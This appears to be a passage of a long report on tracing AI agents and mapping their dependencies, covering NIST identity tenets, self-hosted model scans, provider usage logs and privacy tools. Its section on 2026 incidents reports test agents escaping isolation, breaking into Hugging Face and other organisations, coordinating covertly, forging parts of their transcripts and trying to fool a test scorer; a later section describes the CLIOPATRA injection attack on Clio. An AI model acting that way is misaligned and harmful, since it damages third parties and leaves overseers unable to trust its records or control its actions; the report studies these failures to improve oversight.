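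A dependency map is one of the less demanding purposes, since it needs the names of companies and products but not of users. Liability requires more, because the user has to connect the purchase to her own request before she can claim a refund. Nobody knows which trip will go wrong, so the records have to contain that connection from the start, even if hardly anyone reads it. Encryption to an auditor seems to suit liability best, because services could not follow the user from one site to another, but the auditor could still join the records after a complaint. The auditor would hold the key to many people's activities, so it would need rules about when it could use that key.

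### NIST's ten tenets

NIST has mainly considered agents' records within a single organisation. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking how organisations might identify agents "in an enterprise architecture" and what information about them was essential. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* covers auditing and non-repudiation, which means that a party can't later deny what it did.

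NIST received about 650 replies by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that one early decision was to consider consumers' agents as well as those inside companies.

NIST published ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and others should be able to trace it back to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. It should leave a tamper-evident record of its actions that it can't alter.

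Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise don't trust an agent to keep its own records, but they go further and want an auditing service that is independent of the user, the agent and the tool. Judging by the summary, a company could satisfy NIST's requirement with a secure log on its own servers. That would protect the record from an agent that might try to cover up a mistake, but it would do little for a customer who suspects the company.

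Some of NIST's work extends beyond one organisation. An airline that wanted to trace a visiting agent to whoever launched it would need information from another company. Consumers' agents also deal mostly with outside services. Galluzzo spoke of components for tracing delegated actions "across different borders and boundaries". @IT reports that NIST has pointed to Transaction Tokens, a draft IETF method for passing details of a permission along a chain of calls.

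NIST says that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to test commercial products in its laboratory, publish a practice guide with worked examples, and share its findings with standards bodies. This could make it easier for companies to produce compatible records, but there is no requirement in the published accounts to share those records or disclose suppliers. The flight-search company could follow the tenets and log every call to P, but the deployers that rely on its tool might still be unable to see those calls.

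## How the agent intrusions of 2026 were traced to their operators

Most of the records described so far are designed for agents that do roughly what their operators want. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking skill got onto the internet from test environments that the companies had meant to keep offline, and broke into other organisations' systems. Anyone trying to trace those agents to their operators had to use records that were not designed for that purpose.

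### When each party knew

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by a system of autonomous AI agents. The company said it did not know which model the agents used. It had already reported the attack to the authorities. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described intrusions into three unnamed organisations.

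| | Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | Three organisations (Anthropic's agents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | From April |
| Affected organisation noticed | By 13 July, when it cut the agents off | Two had noticed nothing; Anthropic had not yet reached the third |
| Operator knew its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 24 July |
| Affected organisation learned who the operator was | 20 July | 27 July for the two that Anthropic reached |
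| Public learned who the operator was | 21 July | 30 July |
| Records that made the link | Both companies' records, compared | Anthropic's own transcripts |
| Time from first intrusion to link | 9 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

For most of its nine-day delay, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it. The other organisations' delays were much longer because neither they nor Anthropic were looking.

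### How two investigations met

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that explains how the two companies made the connection. On 17 July, after reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this on 16 July.)

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its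 attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI machine.

The stolen credentials linked the two companies' records, in effect acting as a shared identifier, though neither company had planned for this. The match might have taken longer if OpenAI had cancelled the credentials without speaking to Hugging Face.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop its agents. After an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. An agent identifier would have added little, because the responders already knew which test was involved. After another alert on 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its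 cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

### What the logs showed about 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found.

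OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents had found a way to leave messages in the package service. The investigators worked from a copy of about 1.2 million entries in that service, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

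The investigators followed work from one agent to another by matching messages to transcripts. One agent, which gave itself a name beginning with PHASEONE, handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. These links are much like a delegation chain, except that the investigators had to rebuild them from the text of messages.

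A dependency map based on how OpenAI had set up the tests would have shown many separate agents using one package service, with no arrows between agents. A trace that left out the content of calls would have shown much the same, because messages between agents looked like requests to the package service. The content was the main evidence of any dependency between the agents, although dependency maps can usually be drawn without it.

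In the attack on Hugging Face, the logs were much stronger evidence of whose agents were involved than of what the agents wanted. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The company had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used and matched them with its own platform's logs. Hugging Face, which referred to a single agent, inferred that it wanted to steal the answers to the test. The METR investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had the same transcripts but still described an attempt to steal solutions.

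### What the logs left out

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, the investigators could also estimate how complete the transcripts were, which is rarely possible. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest had been lost when the agents' software reset itself. Agents had also passed files to one another through outside services, though the investigators believe this was a small share of the traffic.

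In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board, because by 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that held it, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day.

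Names also confused the investigators. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of some joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators never found out why a large share of the attacking agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July.

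They also depended on OpenAI for all their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from deletions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This arrangement was still much weaker than the one in the proposed auditing standard, where an independent record keeper would have held its own copy of the data from the start.

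### Marks added by the agent

An identifier can save at most the time between noticing an intrusion and learning whose agent was responsible. For Hugging Face, that was about a week, from 13 to 20 July. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, so an identifier would have saved them no time.

An agent that adds its own identifier can also leave it out. Signing requests doesn't prevent this, because the agent can send unsigned ones. It might also steal a key and sign as something else. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets in its systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool. They could have taken a signing key from the same store.

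It is less clear that the agents would have wanted to hide from Hugging Face. METR found that they understood the attack to be outside their task, and that at least a fifth showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. But when they gave a reason, it was always that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not a human reader. On the message board they signed their messages with names they chose, presumably because this helped them get replies. They had no comparable reason to name themselves to Hugging Face.

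Anthropic's agents might well have kept a label that their software added by default. Anthropic's instructions told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and for most of each run they believed the real systems they found were part of the exercise, so they would have had little motive to remove the label. It would then have remained in the logs of organisations that did not know there was anything to look for.

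### Marks added by the operator's network

An operator can instead have equipment at the edge of its network mark everything that leaves, whether or not the agent cooperates. The simplest mark is an internet address, which every connection already has. The operator publishes a block of addresses as its own, along with an emergency contact, and sends all its agents' traffic from that block. The equipment could also add a signature to each web request, but it would have to decrypt the request first.

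An address usually identifies a company or a network, and the company then has to search its own logs for the agent, which can also be difficult. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for the package service, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what.

Hugging Face might not have seen the mark. The agents ran much of the attack from the outside machine, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. Traffic from that machine would have carried a Modal address, and OpenAI's mark would have gone no further than the machine. But Hugging Face did retrieve logs from it, so it might have found the mark there and called OpenAI on 13 or 14 July. That would have shortened the uncertainty by about six days, though the intrusion was already over by then.

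The OpenAI machine name that Hugging Face found happened to serve as something like this mark, and it helped to confirm the link on 20 July. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name, or whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's. A public list of such names and their owners might have made the name useful sooner.

Two details in Anthropic's account would also have made a network mark less useful. The agents had reached the internet from, or while working with, the test environment of an outside company, Irregular, so the mark might have identified Irregular, and someone would still have had to find out whose model Irregular had been testing. And one of the three organisations came into contact with the agent when the organisation's own system downloaded a file the agent had put on a public service. That service could have recorded the mark, but the organisation would at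 first have seen only the service.

A more basic difficulty is that both companies thought these agents had no open route to the internet. An operator has no obvious reason to label traffic it believes doesn't exist, so the agents' traffic would have been marked only if the company marked everything leaving any of its networks. Equipment that could do this reliably could also block the traffic, which would be better. Marking is still useful when the block fails, and it should run on separate equipment so that one fault doesn't disable both.

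Reading the existing logs sooner would probably have helped more than either kind of mark. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight about its own system, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so a prompt review could have found it about three months sooner.

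### Test runs and ordinary deployments

Two of the best-equipped AI companies were testing these agents without the safeguards they put on their commercial products. Both companies had kept detailed transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could also pay for a large investigation, and gave METR's team free access to its models, worth about $400,000 by the team's estimate.

A travel company whose agent broke into an airline's systems would probably have much less evidence. It might keep only 1% of its traces and no prompts, and the model provider might never have sent it the model's reasoning. The airline would have only its own logs.

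The operators in these cases also came forward. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on the day OpenAI found it, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent". A criminal would not have reported the link, and a small company afraid of being sued might not have either.

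The known cases are also only those that someone looked for. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Without that announcement, the two organisations Anthropic reached might still not know about the break-ins.

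## What goes unrecorded: self-hosted models, open weights and calls between organisations

OpenAI and Anthropic could trace their agents because they had kept the transcripts of the test runs. When a company runs an agent on its own copy of a model, no outside provider has a log of the model calls. Other calls leave records, but different companies hold them and have little reason to share them with one another.

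### Who could still see something

The flight-search company on the Lisbon trip could stop renting a model from P and run one on its own machines. Its model calls would then stay inside its network, and the only record of them would be whatever its own software kept.

The model would probably be an open-weight one, meaning that its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer therefore has no log, even when somebody else does. Many hosting companies sell access to open-weight models, and each can log its own customers' calls. To count the agents that depend on one such model, a researcher would have to ask every host, and would still miss agents whose operators had downloaded the model themselves.

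Records also stop at the boundary between organisations. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft addressed to an IETF working group, points out that no single organisation observes all of a delegation chain that crosses several. Such chains may be common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 tool servers that ask users to log in and found that 81 connect onward to another service. A deployer's trace of a call to one of those 81 would normally end at the tool server. The 119 are not a random sample, because the researchers had to leave out servers that they couldn't register with or that companies restricted to their own staff.

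| Situation | Who could still see something | What they could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company runs a model on its own hardware | Its own staff | Every call, if they log it |
| It rents the hardware | The cloud company as well | How much computing power it uses, and when |
| It leaves the model server open to the internet | Anyone who scans for such servers | Which models are installed, but not who uses them |
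| A hosting company serves an open-weight model | The host, but not the developer | Calls from that host's customers |
| A chain passes through several companies | Each company on the chain | Its own customer and its own suppliers |

A deployer could see further down the chain if every service checked each request with the organisation that started it. Reece advises against relying on such checks. They would slow requests down, make them fail whenever the first organisation was offline, and tell that organisation each time and place its agent's authority was used. The record of distant calls that would reduce privacy is the same record a deployer would need to map dependencies between agents.

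### Why long chains vanish first

If 60% of organisations record their agents' calls and share the records, each independently of the others, the shared records will cover the whole of a chain of calls through three organisations only 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

"Complete" means that every organisation on the chain has supplied its record. An investigator needs all of these records to follow one request from end to end, but mapping which companies supply which takes fewer, because either company can report the link between them. Both links in a three-company chain appear if the middle company shares its records, or if it withholds them but the other two share theirs. If each company shares 60% of the time, that happens 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 74.4% of the time.

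| Organisations in the chain | Every organisation shares | At least one end of every link shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 36.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 56.7% |

Long chains are worst affected in both columns, so the surviving records make chains look shorter than they are. If equal numbers of chains ran through two, three and four organisations, chains through four would make up a third of all real chains but only 18% of those with complete records.

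The assumption of independence is probably wrong, and the effect depends on which organisations share their records. If a law or a large customer brought whole chains into the scheme together, as many as 60% of chains could be complete. But if 90% of deployers and 90% of model providers share, and only 10% of the tool companies between them do, just 8.1% of chains are complete, even though on average about 63% of the organisations on a chain share. This second case seems more realistic, because the search company gains little by disclosing that it runs on P. The links between companies could still be traced in 83% of chains, but only because the model providers had handed over their customer lists.

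### Why the gaps favour large providers on the map

Unlike the traces that a deployer drops by random sampling, the organisations missing from a map of dependencies are not a random selection. A hosted provider has to count its customers' calls in order to bill them, so it has a record whether or not anyone cares about dependencies. Nobody bills a company for calls to a model that it downloaded. A regulator can also name the large providers and write to them, which it can't do with thousands of unknown companies running their own models. And some of those companies chose to run their own models to keep outsiders away from their data, so they are unlikely to volunteer records. (Regulators of derivatives markets have a similar problem with trades that firms don't report.)

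Suppose 60 of 100 agents call P and the other 40 run their own copies of one open-weight model. If the records cover 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the map shows 54 agents that depend on P and 4 that run the open-weight model. The map omits six of P's users but still overstates P's share, which appears to be 93% instead of 60%.

If both coverage rates were known, dividing each recorded count by its rate would correct this (54 ÷ 0.9 = 60 and 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40). P's rate is fairly easy to check against its bills, but finding the other group's rate requires estimating how many agents the records missed.

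### A flaw in the weights

An outage at P would stop any of its 60 agents that had no fallback. The other 40 share a model, but it can't cause a similar outage because each agent has its own copy, which would keep working even if the developer went bankrupt.

They do share any flaw in the weights. If a phrase makes the model ignore its instructions, it will probably do so in all 40 agents. P could fix such a flaw for all its customers by replacing one model, but each of the 40 operators would have to hear about the flaw and install a new file.

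Records of network calls can't be used to find these 40 agents, because the model calls never leave the operators' machines. A record of the exact model version, or a hash of the model file, is more useful. If two companies' hashes match, they are running identical weights. The model's name is weaker evidence, because `mistral:latest` may refer to different files on two servers if their operators downloaded it at different times.

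A hash can also fail to link related copies of a model. Operators often run compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. Compression changes the file and therefore the hash, but a flaw in the original may well remain. A good record would also name the original model and the compression method, so that someone could find related versions of a flawed file as well as exact copies.

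### Scanning for model servers

Some self-hosted models are visible to outsiders because their operators have left them open to the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, has no built-in password protection. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but several common installation methods expose it to the internet. Anyone can then ask the server which models it holds.

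In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for Ollama servers from February 2025 to February 2026. On all but three days, they tried Ollama's usual port on every address in IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address. They asked each server that answered for its list of models and software version, and sent no prompts. They found servers at 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 answered on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses answered on just one day.

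The yearly total is a poor guide to how many servers run at once, and it counts a server twice if its address changes. The daily figure is better, but covers only servers left open to the internet. Xu and colleagues note that they could not see servers behind firewalls or password-protected gateways, on other ports, or on IPv6. A bank with a hundred model servers secured this way would add nothing to the count. The scan also did not look for other programs that companies use to serve models.

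SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a similar scan by security researchers working with the internet-scanning company Censys. They found 175,108 servers in 293 days, more than Xu and colleagues found in a longer period, so the totals depend on the scanning method. About 48% of the servers advertised that they could call tools. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that operators are connecting models to other systems, but the advertised capability may only describe what the installed model can do.

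The scans are more useful for showing what the servers have in common. SentinelLABS found the same compression format, Q4_K_M, on 48% of servers, and the same three model families (Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2) were the most common however it counted. It warns that a flaw in how compressed models handle certain text could affect many servers at once, though it doesn't report any such flaw.

Flaws in Ollama itself are better documented. Xu and colleagues picked five that newer versions had fixed and tracked the addresses still running older versions. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of these addresses had upgraded. Many of the others had disappeared, and new servers running old software had replaced them. The most common version over the year was released in 2024, before the fix for a flaw that let attackers run their own code on the server. A register of model files would therefore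 be more useful if it also recorded the program that runs them.

At least one count covers agents rather than models. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), a security blog post, reports that Censys found 63,070 live copies of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, on 31 March 2026. The number had fallen sharply since February after repeated security warnings. Some of that fall may reflect owners who closed their agents to the internet but kept using them. A scan can't distinguish these owners from those who stopped using OpenClaw.

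### Counting tool servers

MCP servers, which give agents access to tools, are harder to find because they don't use a fixed port. Since late 2025, researchers have searched for them using several methods, with very different results.

SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers open to the internet with no access controls. Zhou and colleagues searched two databases of internet scans, then contacted each candidate to check that it responded as an MCP server should. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a dedicated scan that began on 24 April 2026. In the preprint *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent researcher Padilla combined eleven sources, such as software registries and lists of website certificates.

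| Source | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SiliconANGLE, on Bitsight | Open servers without access controls, December 2025 | About 1,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers, with or without access controls | 7,973, from 28,715 candidates |
| Censys | Services that answered by 28 April 2026 | 12,520, at 8,758 addresses |
| Censys, update | The same, by 6 May 2026 | Over 21,000 |
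| Padilla | Servers confirmed in four searches in July 2026 | 640 |

These counts do not show a trend. Censys's count rose by more than two-thirds in eight days, probably because its scanner was still catching up. Padilla's much smaller total includes only servers that his sources led him to and that responded during his searches. Of the 464 servers he confirmed on 21 July, 193 did not respond three days later, so even an accurate list would soon be out of date.

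Unchecked lists can badly overcount MCP servers. Fewer than a third of Zhou and colleagues' candidates turned out to be live MCP servers. They checked 100 of the live ones by hand and found one mistake. Live servers also include many copies. In Censys's data, 43% of the services offered the same set of tools as at least one other, and one address hosted 177 services. Censys also found a server with what looked like a company's secret keys, but concluded that it was most likely a decoy set up to attract attackers.

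All of these methods miss tool servers that run on the user's own machine, which no scanner can reach. Scans also reveal little about what a tool depends on. Censys found 61 services for searching and booking travel and could read their tools' names and descriptions, but a tool called `search_flights` looks the same from outside whether or not it runs on P.

### Downloads and token shares

Download counts cover some of what scans can't see, including models behind firewalls and tools on people's laptops. A site that distributes models or software counts how often it sends each file, which may have little to do with how much the file is used. A company whose test system downloads a model 200 times a day adds 200 to the count each day, while a bank that downloads the model once and copies it to 500 servers adds one. The bank's servers matter far more to a map of dependencies than the test system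 does. The count also leaves out copies downloaded from other sites.

The first kind of error may be common. Xu and colleagues suggest that the addresses they saw on only one day may have belonged to automated tests and other short-lived systems, each of which may have downloaded a new copy of its model. Downloads are more useful for showing that a file has spread than for estimating how many agents use it.

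OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers, offers a closer measure of use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) draws on its records of over 100 trillion tokens of text. The researchers had no access to the prompts or answers, but the records held the model, provider, time, number of tokens and whether the request involved tools, which is most of what a dependency map needs from a model call.

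In the study's data, open-weight models handled about a third of tokens by late 2025. Over the year, open-weight models from China averaged 13.0% of tokens, open-weight models from elsewhere 13.7%, and closed models from outside China 70%.

The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call the service a representative view of how people use models. That seems too strong. People who choose a routing service probably want to compare many models or find cheap ones, so open-weight models may be over-represented. The data also leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. That last omission may cause the study to undercount open-weight use, and the data don't show which error is larger. Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of agents, since one agent that reads long documents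 can use as many tokens as a thousand that answer short questions.

OpenRouter also had a record of every open-weight token in the study, and the company hosting the model probably did too. The one-third share shows that open-weight models are used heavily, but not how much of that use goes unrecorded. None of these methods measures what share of use is recorded, but together they strongly suggest that self-hosted models are too common to ignore.

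### Asking compute providers

Agents that run without a deployer still need machines and tools, so Chan and colleagues look to the companies that supply them.

Running agents on a large scale takes enough computing power to be noticeable, so a compute provider could look for customers who do it and ask them for proof that they use identifiers or keep logs. Since businesses commonly rent their computing, a few providers could reach many of these customers. As a rough indication, ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of the open Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues found, counting each server once for every day it answered. But SentinelLABS placed about a third of the servers it found on home and telephone-company networks, where there may be no cloud company to ask.

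A size threshold makes sense for the risk of one user running a vast number of agents, but it works badly for shared flaws. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often, `smollm2:135m`, is a 271-megabyte file that needs very little computing power. If that file had a flaw, ten thousand small servers could all run it without any of them coming near the threshold.

The main objection is surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that a compute provider monitoring its customers' systems could infer sensitive information about the people who use them. They add that because a few companies dominate the market, monitoring their users would mean monitoring much of society, and that attackers could steal the information if security was lax. They suggest exploring schemes in which the provider does not hold the logs, and more openness about what providers collect and what governments request from them.

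Openness would help people notice abuse, but it wouldn't limit what providers collect. It might be better for a provider to collect less, by asking large customers to declare their model files and roughly how many agents they run instead of inspecting their machines. Some customers would lie or forget. Xu and colleagues propose a still milder measure, in which cloud companies warn customers whose Ollama servers are open to the internet. The companies would learn only what an outside scanner could already find out.

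### Asking tool providers

An agent that runs on a home computer still has to contact an airline to buy a ticket. If airlines and banks accepted only agents with identifiers, they could record agents that leave no trace with any model or compute provider.

Agents could avoid this by using the ordinary website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest better tests for telling software from people, or requiring proof of a human's identity for high-risk actions, as banks already do. They acknowledge that an agent might forge or steal identity documents. Identity checks also reduce people's privacy, so they call for research into ways for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

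They also expect many users and developers to prefer the official interface because it is easier to use. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity suggests that this won't always hold, since an easier interface is little help to an agent that the site would block.

Users who run their own agents would also bear most of the burden if tool providers accepted only agents from approved deployers. Chan and colleagues suggest providing free software for adding identifiers, and rewarding compliance instead of refusing service. As US precedents, they cite reduced fines for health organisations that follow recognised standards for protecting patient records, and a 2023 proposal to shield companies with good cybersecurity from private lawsuits. Such rewards would matter mostly to businesses, which is probably acceptable if the aim is to map dependencies.

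An identifier on a self-hosted agent would show that the agent exists, but not which weights it runs. Its agent card could identify the weights by including a hash of the model file, which takes up one line and discloses almost nothing about the user. But every site the agent visited, including malicious ones, could then use the hash to check whether the agent had a known flaw. Operators could reduce that risk by leaving the hash off the card and reporting it to a register with restricted access.

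## Provider logs: published usage studies and the court order on ChatGPT conversations

A company that runs its own model can keep its logs private, but when a company uses a provider's model, every call leaves a record with the provider. A large provider's logs therefore cover thousands of deployers. Anthropic has published summaries of what it learns from its logs, and a US court has ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations.

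### What a million tool calls showed

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is probably the most detailed study of agents from a provider's own logs. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. It also uses records from Anthropic's own Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish.

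For each API call, Claude estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved. The researchers then looked at groups of similar calls, because privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying text.

| Finding | Records | What it adds to a dependency map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls | API | A rough idea of which sector would lose most in an outage at Anthropic |
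| 80% of calls come from agents that seem to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | API | Nothing |
| 73% of calls seem to have a person involved | API | No link, but a person might notice a failure and step in |
| 0.8% of actions seem irreversible | API | No link, but some idea of the harm that wrong answers could do |
| Half of Claude Code's turns last under about 45 seconds; by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September | Claude Code | Nothing |
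| New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in over 40% | Claude Code | No link, but a hint of growing reliance |

Nearly all of this concerns usage. Even the first row is a weak guide to dependency, because the researchers sampled calls rather than agents. If ten coding agents each make 900 calls a day and 90 booking agents each make 100, the coding agents make half of the calls but are only a tenth of the agents.

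Anthropic also says its figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. The researchers couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, and they couldn't reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same run of an agent. If a customer's travel agent and its sub-agent both used Claude, Anthropic would have both sets of calls but might not know that one agent had started the other.

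Providers could learn more about dependencies from their raw logs than the published figures show. An agent's software usually sends the model a list of the tools it may call, so the provider receives tool names from each customer. The provider could count how many customers' agents have a tool called `search_flights`, though different developers may use that name for different services. In the earlier example of ten agents, these lists would still not show that two of the agents reach provider P, because they do so only through the search tool.

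Other published studies have similar gaps. In a 2025 study cited by Anthropic, Yang and colleagues analysed usage data from Perplexity and found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but its subject is how people direct a coding agent. The OpenRouter study came closer to showing dependencies, because its records included the provider that handled each request.

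### Turning conversations into groups

Anthropic's researchers did this work with a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced. It lets analysts study millions of conversations without reading them. If the Lisbon traveller had mentioned a medical appointment while asking for a flight, Clio would handle her request like this:

1. A model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. The answer might be "find a flight within a budget".
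2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these to sort the conversations into groups. Hers lands among other requests for flights.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
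5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains something private.
6. Analysts browse the groups, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% into the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When they checked the output from 5,000 real conversations, they found no group that revealed private information.

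Some of these protections remove information needed to map dependencies. Clio treats details that could identify a small business as private, so it should remove any group that named a small supplier. The minimum group size also removes links that few customers share. A payment service called by the agents of only four banks could be very important and still never appear.

Anthropic can switch off the protections when it uses Clio to look for abuse. It drops the minimum size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. One such search found accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. The resellers' customers depended on Anthropic, perhaps without knowing it, and this is the closest either study comes to finding an indirect dependency.

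In spring 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only the final categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their results for confidential information, among other things, but could not block a finding because it was inconvenient.

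The pilot would have been of little use for mapping dependencies between companies. According to its appendix, Anthropic included no data from API customers or its business plans (Team and Enterprise), so the researchers could not see the agents that other companies build on Claude.

### How a group can reveal one person

The minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are real. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) described an attack that fills a group with fake members. They tested it on their own copy of Clio, with invented medical conversations as targets.

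The attacker already knows a few facts about someone, such as her age and one symptom, and wants to learn her illness. He submits fake conversations similar enough to hers to be placed in the same group. The fakes bring the group up to the minimum size, and they contain instructions that steer the summarising model into including her details. In the tests, the attack often recovered the illness, and the answers it gave were rarely wrong. The model that checks for private information did not reliably catch the leaks.

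The attack would be harder on the real service. Clio analyses only a sample of conversations, so an attacker might have to submit millions to get enough of them into the sample. Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London for the pilot, and the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who knows about an outside study in advance and plants conversations for it.

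Plain counts of suppliers would be safer than written summaries, because they wouldn't involve a model that could follow an attacker's instructions. The counts would still need protection against fake accounts. If a provider named a tool only when at least 50 customers used it, someone who used the tool from 49 accounts could find out whether anyone else used it by checking whether the provider named it.

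### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The news organisations and authors suing OpenAI have sought much more than group summaries, because they want to know what answers ChatGPT gave its users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems without permission, and the case now combines 16 lawsuits.

OpenAI was deleting some ChatGPT output logs in the normal course of business. The issue first came before the court in January 2025, in the case *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025). On 13 May, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as she wrote when she later refused to reconsider the order.

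The Decoder reported that the order covered the conversations of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, including conversations they had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased after 30 days. The order also covered API customers, except those whose contracts said OpenAI would keep none of their data.

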